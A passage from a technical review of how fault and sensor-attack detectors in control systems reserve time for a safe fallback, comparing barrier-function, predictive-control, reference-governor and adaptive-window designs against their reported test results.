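However, the machine can leave the p-fault-tolerant set without failing the test if g rises slowly enough. An alarm in the buffer set may then leave fewer than p steps, or none, and Ballotta and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover this case. Their conditions make the region g ≤ 0 invariant for the healthy machine, but not the smaller region g ≤ −γ. A designer who needs p steps after every alarm would have to add a rule, such as starting the fallback as soon as the readings leave the smaller region.

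A larger p-fault-tolerant set gives the normal controller more freedom, so Ballotta and colleagues look for the function g with the largest set. Searching for g and γ together is a nonconvex problem, in which a solver can get stuck on a poor solution, so they alternate. They first fix γ and a small ball of states around the operating point, and find a g that works for both. Then they keep g, enlarge the ball as far as possible, recompute γ and search for a new g. Searching for g and enlarging the ball are both convex problems that solvers handle quickly, though the final result may not be the best possible. After the last round, they raise γ until the inequality above holds.

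### Tests against a Kalman filter

Ballotta and colleagues compared their detector with a standard one that combines a *Kalman filter* and a *chi-squared test*. The filter estimates the state by combining the model's prediction with each new reading. The test adds up the squared residuals of the last ten steps, scaled by the expected noise, and raises an alarm if the sum is too large to be due to chance. Each comparison used 150 simulated runs of 100 steps, with a fault after step 30. In the linear system, the fault makes one of the two state variables grow by 10% per step instead of shrinking by 10%.

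| System | Noise | Detector | False detections | Missed detections | Mean steps to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gaussian | Kalman filter | 1.5% | 27.5% | 18.4 |
| Linear | Gaussian | barrier function | 12.9% | 9.8% | 2.8 |
| Linear | uniform | Kalman filter | 97.5% | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| Linear | uniform | barrier function | 10.1% | 0.25% | 1.1 |
| Nonlinear | Gaussian | Kalman filter | 0.5% | 47.9% | 29.9 |
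| Nonlinear | Gaussian | barrier function | 25.1% | 35.1% | 1.9 |
| Nonlinear | uniform | Kalman filter | 9.3% | 57.8% | 25.3 |
| Nonlinear | uniform | barrier function | 9.6% | 43.7% | 3.1 |

On the linear system with Gaussian noise, the barrier detector was more than six times as fast as the Kalman filter test but made more than eight times as many false detections. A lower threshold would have made the Kalman filter test faster too, so part of the difference comes from the settings. The fairest comparison is on the nonlinear system with uniform noise, where both detectors had nearly the same rate of false detections. The barrier detector needed 3.1 steps there and the Kalman filter 25.3, although the Kalman filter was at a disadvantage because it used a linear approximation of the system.

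The false detections under uniform noise are surprising because uniform noise is bounded, and the theory rules out false alarms for bounded noise when β is large enough. A rate of about 10% suggests that the chosen β was too small for the noise in the simulations. The injected fault could also exceed the design's assumptions. The design allows for faults of up to 0.2, but the injected fault equals 0.2 times the second state variable, so it exceeds the bound once that variable passes 1, and the safe set allows values up to 3.

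All the case studies use p = 1, a reserve of one step, so they don't test whether the method can reserve a longer reaction time. In the last one, which models three connected water tanks, a step lasts 0.01 seconds. The design therefore guarantees only 0.01 seconds to react after an alarm, while the inlet valve in the earlier tank example took 3 seconds to close. A pump sticks at full flow at step 500, and the alarm sounds at step 600, a delay of 1 second, although the paper gives it as 0.1 seconds. The water levels had barely changed by then. The tanks stayed safe because they fill slowly, and the one-step reserve contributed little.

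### An alarm at an inner boundary

An alarm at the edge of the safe set comes too late if the response takes any time, so Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, put the alarm on a boundary inside the set. They consider an attacker who takes over some of a machine's actuators. The designer knows which actuators are vulnerable, but not when an attack will start or what commands the attacker will send.

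Their barrier function B is also negative inside the safe set, and the detector checks how fast it rises. The exact rate depends on the commands the actuators are actually following, which are unknown during an attack, so the detector estimates it by taking two readings of B a short time τ apart and dividing the change by τ. If the second derivative of B never exceeds η, this estimate is wrong by at most ητ/2. The detector adds that error to the estimate, so it always uses the highest rate consistent with the readings. This causes some false alarms, which Garg and colleagues accept so that the detector can't miss an attack that would push the machine out of the safe set.

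The inner boundary lies where B = −c. Between it and the edge is a band in which B may still rise, but only at a rate that shrinks with the time t since the machine entered the band:

permitted rate = r c exp(−r t)

Over time t, this rate adds up to a total rise of c (1 − exp(−r t)), which is always less than c. An attacker who stays just below the alarm threshold can therefore never push the machine across the whole band. In the simulated test, r is 0.1 per second and an attack lasts at most 0.934 seconds, so undetected drift during one attack can use at most 9% of the band.

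Recovery after the alarm depends on the strong assumption that, everywhere in the band, the secure actuators can stop B from rising, whatever the vulnerable ones do. The proof also assumes that the recovery controller takes effect at the moment of the alarm. If a machine needs time to react, the designer has to widen the band by B's maximum rate of increase multiplied by the reaction time, as in the rule of Al Maruf and colleagues.

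If the secure actuators can only slow the rise in B, a limit on the length of attacks can compensate. Garg and colleagues note that B may then rise at a rate inversely proportional to the length of the longest attack, provided the machine returns to the inner set before the next attack. *Collaborative design of fault diagnosis and fault tolerance control* (2025) uses a similar rule in a controller that plans ahead, requiring the state to return to an inner set within a fixed time. The controller also reserves a share of the available control input for each of its control policies.

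The test simulates a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that has to hover at 5 metres while an attacker repeatedly takes over one motor. The quadrotor must not tilt by more than 0.3 radians, and the inner boundary is at 0.26 radians. It stayed near its target height with the detector and crashed without it. Some attacks caused no alarm because they couldn't push the quadrotor out of the safe set.

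Garg and colleagues also tried their earlier design, which always assumes that the motor is under attack. It crashed even when there was no attack. However, the flight began from a state that didn't meet that design's conditions, so its guarantee never applied. The crash is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem for reacting to attacks instead of withstanding them.

### Plans that always keep a way out

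In *model predictive control*, the controller plans its commands several steps ahead, sends only the first one, and then plans again from the new state at the next step. The designer can keep a margin free by restricting which plans the controller may choose.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes a controller that keeps the margin free by maintaining a backup plan, for machines that find their position with a camera and a neural network. It considers failures in the position estimate while the dynamics model stays correct. To cover a wrong dynamics model as well, the backup plan would have to work under the changed dynamics.

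The design needs a *recovery set*, an invariant set in which the machine can stay safe without the camera. For example, a drone that has landed and turned off its motors stays where it is. At every step, the controller makes a normal plan for the task and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the sensors that remain reliable. It computes the fallback plan's reachable set under all permitted disturbances and estimation errors, and requires every state in that set to be safe and the final states to lie in the recovery set.

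Both plans must start with the same command, and the controller sends that command. If an alarm comes at the next step, the controller carries on with the fallback plan it has already made. Otherwise it makes two new plans. The normal controller can therefore never send a command that would make the fallback impossible.

In one simulation, a drone must cross a road without landing on it. The controller first keeps a landing on the near side possible and slows the drone as it approaches the road. The drone crosses only after the controller has found a plan for landing safely on the far side. With a controller that looks for a landing site only after the camera has failed, the drone lands on the road.

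The shared command reserves exactly one step, or 0.15 seconds for this drone. The proof holds only if the alarm comes without delay, and the drone simulations gave the controller a perfect detector.

The design deals with this by limiting the probability of any delay at all. The detector computes an anomaly score from each camera image, and test runs show what the score was when the estimate first went wrong. A method called *conformal prediction* uses these scores to set the alarm threshold. If n of the test runs contained a failure and the designer chooses a risk δ, the chance of missing the first bad estimate is at most

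δ + 1/(n + 1)

This holds only if the test runs represent the conditions the machine will later face. The designer needs at least nine recorded failures to keep the total at 10% without sounding the alarm constantly.

A second set of simulations tested this with an aircraft taxiing along a runway in changing weather. Its neural network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. With 100 calibration runs and a total risk limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that the detector stopped, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway.

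The designer also chooses the error bound. A wider bound makes the controller more cautious in normal operation because every plan has to allow for larger errors, and a narrower one causes more alarms.

### Holding plans open for a slow diagnosis

A quick test can sometimes detect that something is unusual, but choosing the right response takes longer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) reserve margin for the time this choice takes. Their robot first compares a description of what it sees with descriptions from earlier, uneventful operation. If it finds no similar description, it raises an alarm and asks a large language model whether to continue or which fallback to use.

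These anomalies are objects and situations, such as another drone standing on the landing pad, but a slow diagnosis of a dynamics fault would cause the same problem. While the robot waits for the diagnosis, it may fly past the last point from which it can reach a fallback site.

The controller therefore plans one path to each available recovery set. These plans must share the same commands for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take to answer, and then they branch. The normal plan shares only its first command with them, as in the earlier design. When the quick alarm sounds, the robot follows the shared commands, so it can still reach every available recovery set when the language model's answer arrives. In practice, the robot tends to slow down while it waits.

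In 500 simulated drone flights, this controller always reached the recovery set that the language model chose. The earlier fallback-safe controller, which reserves no time for the answer, reached it in 23% of flights. A controller that started looking for a recovery path only after the danger was confirmed reached it in 15%.

These figures measure whether the drone reached the chosen site, not whether the choice was right. The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds and planned 4 seconds ahead. When the team queried GPT-4 in the cloud from the type of computer the drone carries, an answer with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average, long after the plan would have ended. A faster answer needs less margin, but in a separate test on written scenarios, GPT-4 judged 79% of anomalies correctly when it had to answer at once, compared with 90% when it reasoned step by step.

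The guarantee also doesn't cover the time before the quick alarm, because the K steps begin at the alarm. Every plan uses the same dynamics model and assumes that it is exact and that there are no disturbances. If the model is wrong, identical commands can take the robot somewhere other than the branching point, and the fallback sites may be out of reach.

Later work from the same group shortens the reaction time instead of reserving more time. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to look for fallback sites during normal operation, when a delay of several seconds does no harm. The robot stores the sites and a set of likely hazards, so after an alarm it only has to plan a path. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the stored hazard checks reached a balanced accuracy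 of 90%, compared with 87% for the best model that reasoned on the spot. Their accuracy fell to as low as 66% with other embedding models, which turn the descriptions into numbers. The controller doesn't restrict normal operation to keep a site within reach, so a stored site may be unreachable when the alarm comes.

*RAYA* (2026) also restricts the plans, by adding a learned margin to the predictive controller as a constraint. The margin is an estimate of whether the machine can still recover, and the calculation is light enough to run on the microcontroller of a 35-gram quadrotor. But a learned margin can be wrong in situations unlike its training data, and the hard limits on the controller's commands don't correct that.

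In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), such a learned monitor predicted every fall of a humanoid robot and raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking. Under the strongest pushes, it gave a confident warning an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. Because this is an average, some warnings may be too late for a fallback that needs half a second.

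Diagnosis can also use up the margin it depends on. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) studies machines that permanently lose some resource while they work out what is wrong. Some planners used up their room for recovery on diagnostic tests without checking whether any plan was still safe under every remaining explanation. In experiments with sudden shocks, one measure of their failure rate reached 0.25 to 0.40, above the permitted risk. The proposed planner checks for such a plan after every step that changes the options. Some of the other planners succeeded more often overall, but only by exceeding the risk limit.

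### Commands that suit a healthy and a failed aircraft

To reserve time from onset, a designer must know which commands the machine will receive before the alarm. This is difficult for a controller that replans at every step, because after onset it bases each new plan on a wrong model. *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (Hosseinzadeh, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by fixing a sequence of commands in advance.

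A *reference governor* sits between the operator and an existing controller. If the operator's target would cause the machine to violate a limit, the governor passes on a more cautious one. Reference governors usually recalculate at every step, but this version fixes the targets for an entire detection interval and recalculates only at its end. The machine can't respond to new instructions during the interval, but the designer can compute how the fixed sequence would affect a healthy machine and a failed one.

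The detector runs one Kalman filter for the healthy machine and one for each fault on a list. At the end of the interval, it chooses the model that best fits the readings. The probability of a wrong choice is at most proportional to exp(−ρ). For a given level of noise, the main part of ρ grows with the square of the distance between two models' predicted outputs. The governor can therefore make faults easier to recognize by choosing targets that drive these predictions apart. It weighs this benefit against how closely the machine follows the operator's target.

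The margin comes from using two sets of limits. The normal limits apply to the healthy machine, and wider limits may apply for a short time after a fault. In the example, a Boeing 747 may normally roll by up to 5 degrees and sideslip by up to 2 degrees. After a fault, these limits widen to 6 and 3 degrees for at most 5 seconds. If the unsafe set begins at the wider limits, the normal limits form a tightened safe set with a margin of one degree for each angle.

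For every fault on the list, the governor simulates the failed machine under the old controller and the planned targets. It accepts the targets only if the failed machine would stay within the relaxed limits during the interval and end in a state from which a new controller could recover.

The constraint guarantee therefore covers the failed machine before the alarm, but only for the relaxed limits. The normal limits are guaranteed only if no fault occurs. Both kinds of limits are also statistical. Some apply to average values, and the limits on the two angles must hold with 95% probability at each step.

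The governor's conditions also leave a gap, because they assume that a fault is present from the start of the interval. If the fault begins partway through, the machine follows the healthy dynamics for a few steps and then the failed dynamics, and the conditions don't check that path. The designer could close the gap by checking a fault at every possible starting step, but this would require several times as many constraints.

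A fault near the end of an interval may also go unnoticed until the end of the next. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues therefore require

recovery time < longest time under relaxed limits − 2 × detection interval

In the 747 test, one step is 0.2 seconds. The detection interval is 6 steps, recovery takes 13, and the relaxed limits may last for 25. The right-hand side is 25 − 12 = 13, which only equals the recovery time, so the test misses the strict requirement by one step.

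In this test, the aircraft loses its vertical stabilizer, the upright fin at the tail. The new controller then steers by using different thrust on the left and right engines. In 100 simulated flights, the aircraft recovered after the loss. In another 1,000 simulations, the detector recognized the failed aircraft every time the governor shaped the targets to reveal faults.

It is unclear how much shaping the targets helped. Without it, the detector recognized the failed aircraft in 58.1% of cases according to the paper's text, but in 97.6% according to its results table. Shaping also lowered the score for following the operator's commands by 34.4%, a large loss if detection improved by only 2.4 percentage points.

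Even with shaping, the detector can choose the wrong model and start the wrong recovery. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues suggest acting only after the detector gives the same result in two consecutive intervals. This makes errors less likely but takes another 1.2 seconds, and the 747 example doesn't leave that much time.

*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* keeps the normal limits during diagnosis. Its controller is safe from the start for a whole range of possible dynamics, and it narrows that range as measurements come in. After a fault within the range, the controller continues with the updated model. If the measurements fit no model in the range, the safety guarantee no longer holds and the system should shut down immediately, which helps only if shutting down is safe.

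### What the designs give up

| Design | What it keeps free | Reserved time | Main assumption | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballotta and colleagues | buffer beyond the level −γ | p steps from an alarm inside the p-fault-tolerant set | bounded faults and noise | 9.6% to 25.1% false detections |
| Garg and colleagues | band inside the edge of the safe set | no fixed time | secure actuators can stop every approach to the edge | 0.934 seconds of recovery control after each alarm |
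| *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* | a path to a recovery set | one step | alarm at the first bad estimate | slower approach to hazards |
| Sinha and colleagues | several recovery paths with a shared start | K steps from the quick alarm | exact dynamics, answer within K steps | slower flight while waiting |
| Hosseinzadeh and colleagues | room between normal and relaxed limits | two detection intervals and the recovery | known list of faults, Gaussian noise | 34.4% lower score for following commands |

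These drawbacks are of different kinds and were found on different machines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The inner-boundary alarm probably interferes least with normal operation, since it does nothing until the machine enters the band, while the predictive controllers and the governor restrict the machine before anything has gone wrong. However, during recovery the quadrotor can't control the direction it faces, and the recovery lasts the full 0.934 seconds even if the attack has already ended.

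The car approaching an obstacle gives an idea of how much such a restriction costs. Suppose its controller must always be able to stop on a slippery road, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, after a total delay of t seconds at constant speed v. At a distance d from the obstacle, the speed must satisfy

v t + v² / (2 × 0.4 × 9.81) ≤ d

At 22 metres, a controller that uses the dry-road model allows 19.9 metres per second. Preparing for a slippery road lowers this limit to 13.1 even with no delay, and a 1-second delay lowers it to 9.8. Halving the delay with a better detector and faster brakes would raise the limit to 11.3. Most of the lost speed therefore comes from preparing for the slippery road, and faster detection can recover only the rest.

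## When is the latest useful moment for an alarm?

The designs so far start from a delay and calculate how much room it needs. A computer can also work in the other direction, using the room a machine has at a given moment to calculate how long the detector may take. Most detectors can trade speed for fewer false alarms, so with a known deadline they can take longer when the machine is far from danger and run faster as it gets close.

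The deadline can change quickly. The car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 20 metres per second, had 1.15 seconds for detection at 80 metres from the obstacle. It has 0.65 seconds at 70 metres and only 0.15 seconds at 60 metres. The deadline also depends on speed. At 15 metres per second, the car would have 1.8 seconds at 60 metres.

### Growing the reachable set until it touches danger

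Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compute the deadline while the machine runs. In their setting, the dynamics model stays correct but sensors report false values, so the controller acts on a wrong state and may issue any command the actuators can carry out. To use the method for a wrong dynamics model, the designer would have to replace the correct model in the calculation with the wider bound that covers every mismatch the system must survive.

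The calculation starts from the most recent state estimate that has left the detector's window, because the detector has finished checking that estimate and the latest readings may already be false. If the estimate is sound, any fault must have begun later. The calculation therefore counts time from the earliest possible onset, as the time budget requires.

From this state, the computer finds the reachable set after one step, two steps and so on, allowing every possible command and every disturbance within the bound. If the set first touches the unsafe set at step t_d + 1, the deadline is t_d steps.

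Adding sets in many dimensions is slow, so Zhang and colleagues use *support functions*. A support function gives the distance a set extends in a chosen direction, and for a sum of sets these distances simply add up. The highest value that coordinate i of the state can take after t steps is then at most

(A^t x₀)_i + Σ [ (A^j B c)_i + ‖row i of A^j B Q‖₁ + ε ‖row i of A^j‖₂ ], summed over j = 0, …, t − 1

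The starting state is x₀, and the matrix B describes how commands change the state. The vector c holds the middle of each command's range, Q holds the half-widths of these ranges, and ε bounds the disturbance. The 1-norm is the sum of absolute values, and the 2-norm is ordinary length. The terms are the starting state carried forward, the mid-range commands, the worst departure from those commands and the worst disturbances. The last two terms change sign for the lowest value.

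These limits form a box around the reachable set. The box may touch the unsafe set before the reachable set does, so the deadline may be too early but never too late. Each step starts again from x₀, so the box doesn't swell the way the repeatedly enclosed square did in the earlier rotation example.

The team also tested the method on a model car with cruise control. In their fitted model, each new speed is 0.8435 times the old speed plus about 0.30 times the command, which ranges from 0 to 7.7. The car updates 20 times per second and must stay between 2 and 10 metres per second. From 4 metres per second, a command of zero brings it to 2.02 after four steps and 1.71 after five. The maximum command brings it to 9.30 after four steps and 10.15 after five. The deadline is therefore four steps, or 0.2 seconds, even without disturbances.

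In the test, the speed sensor began to read 2.5 metres per second too high. The adaptive detector raised an alarm at the first step, but a detector with a fixed window of 30 steps (1.5 seconds) raised one only after the car had left its safe speed range.

### A window as long as the deadline

The detector averages the size of the residuals over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the window's length equal to the deadline. A longer window smooths out more noise but makes the detector slower to react.

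Shortening the window could drop some readings before the detector has finished checking them, so the detector first runs the short-window test on those readings. This step isn't needed when the window is lengthened.

The simulations cover five systems and three kinds of false readings, with 100 runs for each combination. A run counts as having excess false alarms if its false-alarm rate exceeds a set limit.

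| System and readings | Missed deadlines, fixed window | Missed deadlines, adaptive | Excess false alarms, fixed window | Excess false alarms, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch, biased | 96 | 0 | 42 | 73 |
| Vehicle turning, biased | 34 | 0 | 5 | 71 |
| Vehicle turning, delayed | 100 | 76 | 0 | 13 |
| Quadrotor, biased | 99 | 7 | 55 | 73 |
| All 15 combinations (1,500 runs) | 1,132 | 96 | 224 | 478 |

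Adapting the window removed more than 90% of the missed deadlines but roughly doubled the number of runs with excess false alarms. With biased readings, more than half of the runs on every system had too many false alarms, which would be hard to accept if each alarm started a fallback. The comparison lacks a detector with a permanently short window. It might have met the deadlines too, so the results don't show how many false alarms the adaptation avoided.

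A missed deadline doesn't necessarily lead to an accident, since the deadline assumes the worst command at every step. Zhang and colleagues say that the remaining misses occur when false readings hardly affect the machine. Their example is a motor that had 3 missed deadlines in 100 runs. They don't separately explain the 76 misses for the turning vehicle, where delayed readings made the adaptive detector miss the deadline in most runs.

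### Window length and detection delay

Zhang and colleagues argue that the window's length limits the detection delay because readings that have left the window are sound, so any false ones must still be inside it. But a reading leaves the window once it has passed the test, and false readings can pass the test too.

Suppose the residual averages a while the machine is healthy and b after a fault. When the fault has lasted j steps of a window of w steps, the expected average is a + (b − a) j / w. It exceeds the threshold τ when

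j > w (τ − a) / (b − a)

With a = 0.2, b = 2 and τ = 1, a 20-step window triggers an alarm after 9 steps. If b is only 0.9, the average never reaches the threshold, so the alarm never goes off, whatever the window length.

A fault that ends early can also go undetected. With the same values of a, b and τ, a fault lasting 15 steps sets off an alarm only if the window has at most 33 steps, because a longer window dilutes the large residuals with ordinary ones. For 15-step faults on the simulated aircraft, Zhang and colleagues report no undetected faults with windows of up to 35 steps, but 3 in 100 runs with a window of 40, and more with longer windows. They therefore cap the window at 40 steps for this aircraft. They acknowledge that adjusting the window helps only if the test can detect the fault, and leave adjusting the threshold to others.

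An undetected fault can also make later deadlines wrong. Once a false reading has left the window, the computer may use it as the trusted starting state and calculate the reachable set from a state the machine was never in. To give a guarantee, the designer has to show that every fault is either large enough to trigger the alarm within the window or too small to do harm.

### Deadlines from recorded data

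Some designers have no equations for their machine and estimate the deadline from recordings. Akowuah and Kong, in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the fastest change recorded for each sensor to estimate how soon its value could become unsafe. They then look up a detector setting that was fast enough in earlier tests. The detector is a CUSUM that subtracts a fixed allowance from each residual and adds the result to a running total. A smaller allowance gives faster alarms but more false ones.

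The printed formula multiplies the fastest rate by the current reading, although the rate is already in the sensor's units. This makes the deadline too short for readings above 1 and too long for readings below 1. A recording may also not include the fastest change the machine can make, especially after a fault.

The lookup table gives delays measured in tests, not upper limits. The recordings cover about two and a half hours of driving in one car, with simulated faults added. According to the text, an allowance of up to 0.25 meets a one-second deadline for a slowly growing sensor error, but the results table lists a delay of 1.57 seconds at an allowance of only 0.2.

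Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong, in *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS*, use a statistical forecast of each sensor's future values instead. The deadline is when the forecast reaches an unsafe value. In their example, a fault begins at 10 seconds and the deadline falls at 16 seconds. A fixed-window detector raises its alarm at 17.5 seconds, while the variable-window detector can raise one before the deadline.

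However, this kind of forecast follows the expected path, while the actual deadline depends on the fastest possible one. If a fault makes the machine move faster than forecast, the alarm may meet its calculated deadline and still come too late. Akowuah and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may sometimes act on a wrong deadline.

### Recovery takes time too

If the fallback needs time or room to work, the moment the system would reach the unsafe set is too late a deadline for the alarm, even if that time is known exactly. For example, the deviation of the failed-actuator machine from earlier must never exceed 10, but the weaker fallback cannot recover the machine once the deviation passes 7. Suppose this fallback also takes two steps to start, and the machine has just received a new set point, so its deviation may be large.

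| Deviation now | Steps certain to stay within 10 | Steps certain to stay within 7 | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 9 | step 7 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | step 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | step 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | step 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | already too late |

At a deviation of 5, a detector that bases its window on the time left before the system reaches the unsafe set would use four steps. But recovery from there isn't guaranteed, even if the alarm sounds immediately.

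In *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore replace the time to the unsafe set with the *recoverable time window*, the number of upcoming steps in which the machine could still start a successful recovery. A recovery succeeds if it brings the machine into a *target set* inside the safe set without entering the unsafe set on the way. The designer chooses a minimum length for the window, and the detector becomes more sensitive when the calculated window would otherwise fall below that minimum.

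### Does a recovery exist?

After the alarm, the recovery controller can't rely on the suspect sensors. Xu and colleagues therefore look for one sequence of commands that works for every state the machine might be in.

Suppose the recovery would start at a certain future step and last d steps. The computer takes all the states the machine could occupy by then, given any commands in the meantime, and lets them run on for d steps with zero commands and all permitted disturbances. The result is a set L. In a linear system, the recovery commands shift the whole of L without changing its shape. If E contains all the shifts that d steps of permitted commands can produce, and T is the target set, a recovery into the target exists when

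E ∩ (T ⊖ L) ≠ ∅

Here T ⊖ L contains every shift that puts all of L inside T. Greater uncertainty makes L larger and leaves fewer such shifts.

T ⊖ L is a box and E is a zonotope, the type of symmetric shape that also appeared in the design of test commands. A quick search is possible because a zonotope is a sum of line segments. The search starts at the centre of E and takes the segments one at a time, moving along each as close to the centre of the box as the segment's length allows. If it lands in the box at any stage, a recovery exists. With k segments and n state variables, the work grows in proportion to k times n.

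The search can fail even when E and the box overlap, which makes the detector more cautious than necessary. For the next possible starting step, the centre of the box stays the same and E loses only a few segments, so the computer can reuse most of the earlier search.

Xu and colleagues define the problem as keeping every intermediate state safe, but their algorithm confirms this only for zero commands and then checks just the end of the recovery. If the recovery commands could take the machine outside the safe region before it settles, the designer would have to check the whole path.

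### From the recovery to the threshold

Xu and colleagues fix the length of the detector's window and vary the threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets larger errors go unnoticed, so they look for the highest threshold that preserves the chosen recoverable time window.

Suppose a cart must stay within 10 metres of the middle of its track. A recovery lasts five steps and must end within 5 metres of the middle. In each step, a command can move the cart by up to 1 metre, and a disturbance can move it by up to another 0.1 metres. The designer wants recovery to remain possible for three more steps.

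If the cart's estimated position is 5.5 metres from the middle and the estimate may be off by up to θ metres, a misled controller could take the cart out to 5.5 + θ + 3.3 metres in three steps. The recovery then brings it back by 5 metres, while disturbances push it out by up to 0.5. The cart ends at most 4.3 + θ metres from the middle, so θ can't exceed 0.7 if the cart must end within 5 metres.

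At 6 metres, the largest tolerable error is 0.2 metres, and beyond 6.2 metres even a perfect estimate isn't enough. Closer to the middle, the limit levels off at 1.2 metres, because a single command sequence has to bring every possible position into a target range 10 metres wide. The detector's threshold has to keep the unnoticed error below these limits. No threshold helps a cart that normally works at 7 metres, so an adaptive detector still needs a margin.

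The method also needs a range that is certain to contain the machine's real state. Every few steps, a slower calculation finds the smallest number of false sensors that could explain recent data and works out which states remain possible. Between these calculations, a quick update carries the range forward, which widens it. If more sensors are false than the calculation assumes, the real state may lie outside the range and the guarantee no longer holds.

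### Tests of the recovery-guaranteed detector

Xu and colleagues simulated a platoon of vehicles, a lane-keeping car and an aircraft's pitch control, each with three kinds of false readings. They set the detector to preserve a window of three steps, or 0.12 seconds, in which the system could still recover. This recovery window was intact just before the alarm in all 100 runs of each of the nine cases. With a fixed-window detector or an ordinary CUSUM, the recovery window was too short in 37 to 95 of the 100 runs per case.

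This result is weaker than it looks, because the new detector works by preserving the quantity that the test measures. The machine may also still recover when the window is too short, though recovery isn't guaranteed. A single comparison using a small car on a circular track offers more independent evidence. The car recovered with the new detector. When it started from the same point with the fixed-window detector, the alarm came while the car was still on the track, but the car hit an obstacle during its recovery.

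The new detector had the lowest false-alarm rate in seven of the nine cases. For the platoon with biased readings, the rate was 1.31%, against 7.20% for the fixed window and 3.88% for the CUSUM. For the aircraft with biased readings, it was 5.60%, against 3.55% and 4.10%. So the guarantee can, but does not always, lead to extra false alarms.

False alarms become much more frequent when recovery is harder. In a further test on the platoon, the false-alarm rate was 0.63% with the standard noise and target set. Doubling the noise raised it to 18.1%, halving the width of the target set raised it to 23.1%, and making both changes raised it to 53.1%. Such a high rate is a sign that the machine needs more room or a stronger recovery controller.

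### The last moment to brake

If the fallback is a single action such as braking, the deadline is the last moment at which the action still works. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) simulate a one-tenth-scale car among crossing traffic and set the deadline at the last control step before the deceleration needed to avoid contact exceeds the car's maximum. They count an alarm as useful only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds before this deadline. The car's controller plans with a model that omits tyre slip and steering lag, while the simulator includes both.

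They compared 15 conventional detectors, based on quantities such as predicted distance and time to collision, with a signal from the controller's own planning. The planner minimizes a cost subject to a constraint for each obstacle. Its solution includes a *multiplier* for each constraint, which measures how much the cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. The signal is the sum of these multipliers, so it is high when every way of avoiding an obstacle has a high cost, not simply when the obstacle is near. They set the alarm thresholds so that at most 10% of harmless scenarios triggered an alarm.

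Of 2,000 test scenarios, 309 ended in a collision that braking could still have prevented after the first step. The planner's signal gave a useful warning in 69% of these cases and the conventional detectors in 47%. At least one of the two gave a useful warning in 75%, but the combination was not adjusted to the same false-alarm limit.

In the other 78 collisions, both warnings came too late to count as useful. The better of the two came a median of 0.05 seconds after the deadline. If it had come 0.15 seconds earlier, about half of these collisions would have had a useful warning. Delays this small are easy to miss in a test that records only whether an alarm sounded.

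Chahine and colleagues also reran the 85 collisions in which only the planner's signal had given a useful warning, with full braking from the alarm onwards. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them. The researchers haven't found out why it still crashed in the other three.

The calculated deadline depends on the assumed maximum deceleration, so a wrong model can make it dangerously late. In the earlier braking example, relying on the dry-road value meant braking 29 metres too late on the slippery road. If friction may have changed, the calculation has to use the lowest friction the car must handle safely, even though this makes the deadline earlier on every dry road.

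### A switch that lasts half a second

In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) look for the last moment to switch a robot from an aggressive controller with no safety proof to a trusted recovery controller. The recovery controller can provably return the robot to its intended path from any state within a *tube* around that path. The last certified moment to switch is when the robot's predicted motion first leaves the tube. A later return to the tube doesn't extend this deadline, because the robot would have no guarantee of recovery while outside it.

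The proof allows for some error in the model of the recovery controller. Recovery shrinks the distance to the path at a rate γ, so at the tube's edge, a distance r from the path, it pulls the robot inward at a speed of at least γr. The robot stays in the tube as long as disturbances and model errors together push it outward no faster than that. The recovery proof doesn't require an accurate model for the aggressive controller, but predicting when the robot will leave the tube under that controller does.

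Switching controllers late saves time. In 20 simulated drone flights around an obstacle of uncertain size, this method was always safe and reached the goal in 5.2 seconds on average. A safety filter that blended the same two controllers' commands was also safe but took 6.7 seconds. In seven flights, the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching there still kept it safe.

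The team then tested the method on a full-size autonomous racecar in the rain, at speeds of up to 20 metres per second. A change of controllers took half a second, so a switch at the edge of the tube might have come too late. They describe the car's state by V, which combines its sideways error with the rate at which that error is changing. The tube contains the states with V of at most 0.5. The controller looks five seconds ahead and prepares a switch if, at any predicted moment,

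V + λG > 0.5

Here λ is the half second needed for the switch, and G is the rate at which V would change under the recovery controller minus the rate under the aggressive one. If the recovery controller would at first make matters worse, with G = 0.2 per second, the limit on V falls to 0.4. If it would help, with G = −0.2, the limit rises to 0.6. The computer must also choose a switching time before the predicted exit, so that a raised limit doesn't allow the car out of the tube.

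This formula treats the half second as time when the recovery controller is already acting. If the aggressive controller kept control during the changeover, the switch would have to begin at least half a second before the predicted exit. In the one recovery that Berrueta and colleagues describe in detail, the computer predicted a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds ahead. The 0.93 seconds between the switch and the predicted violation would have covered the changeover in either case.

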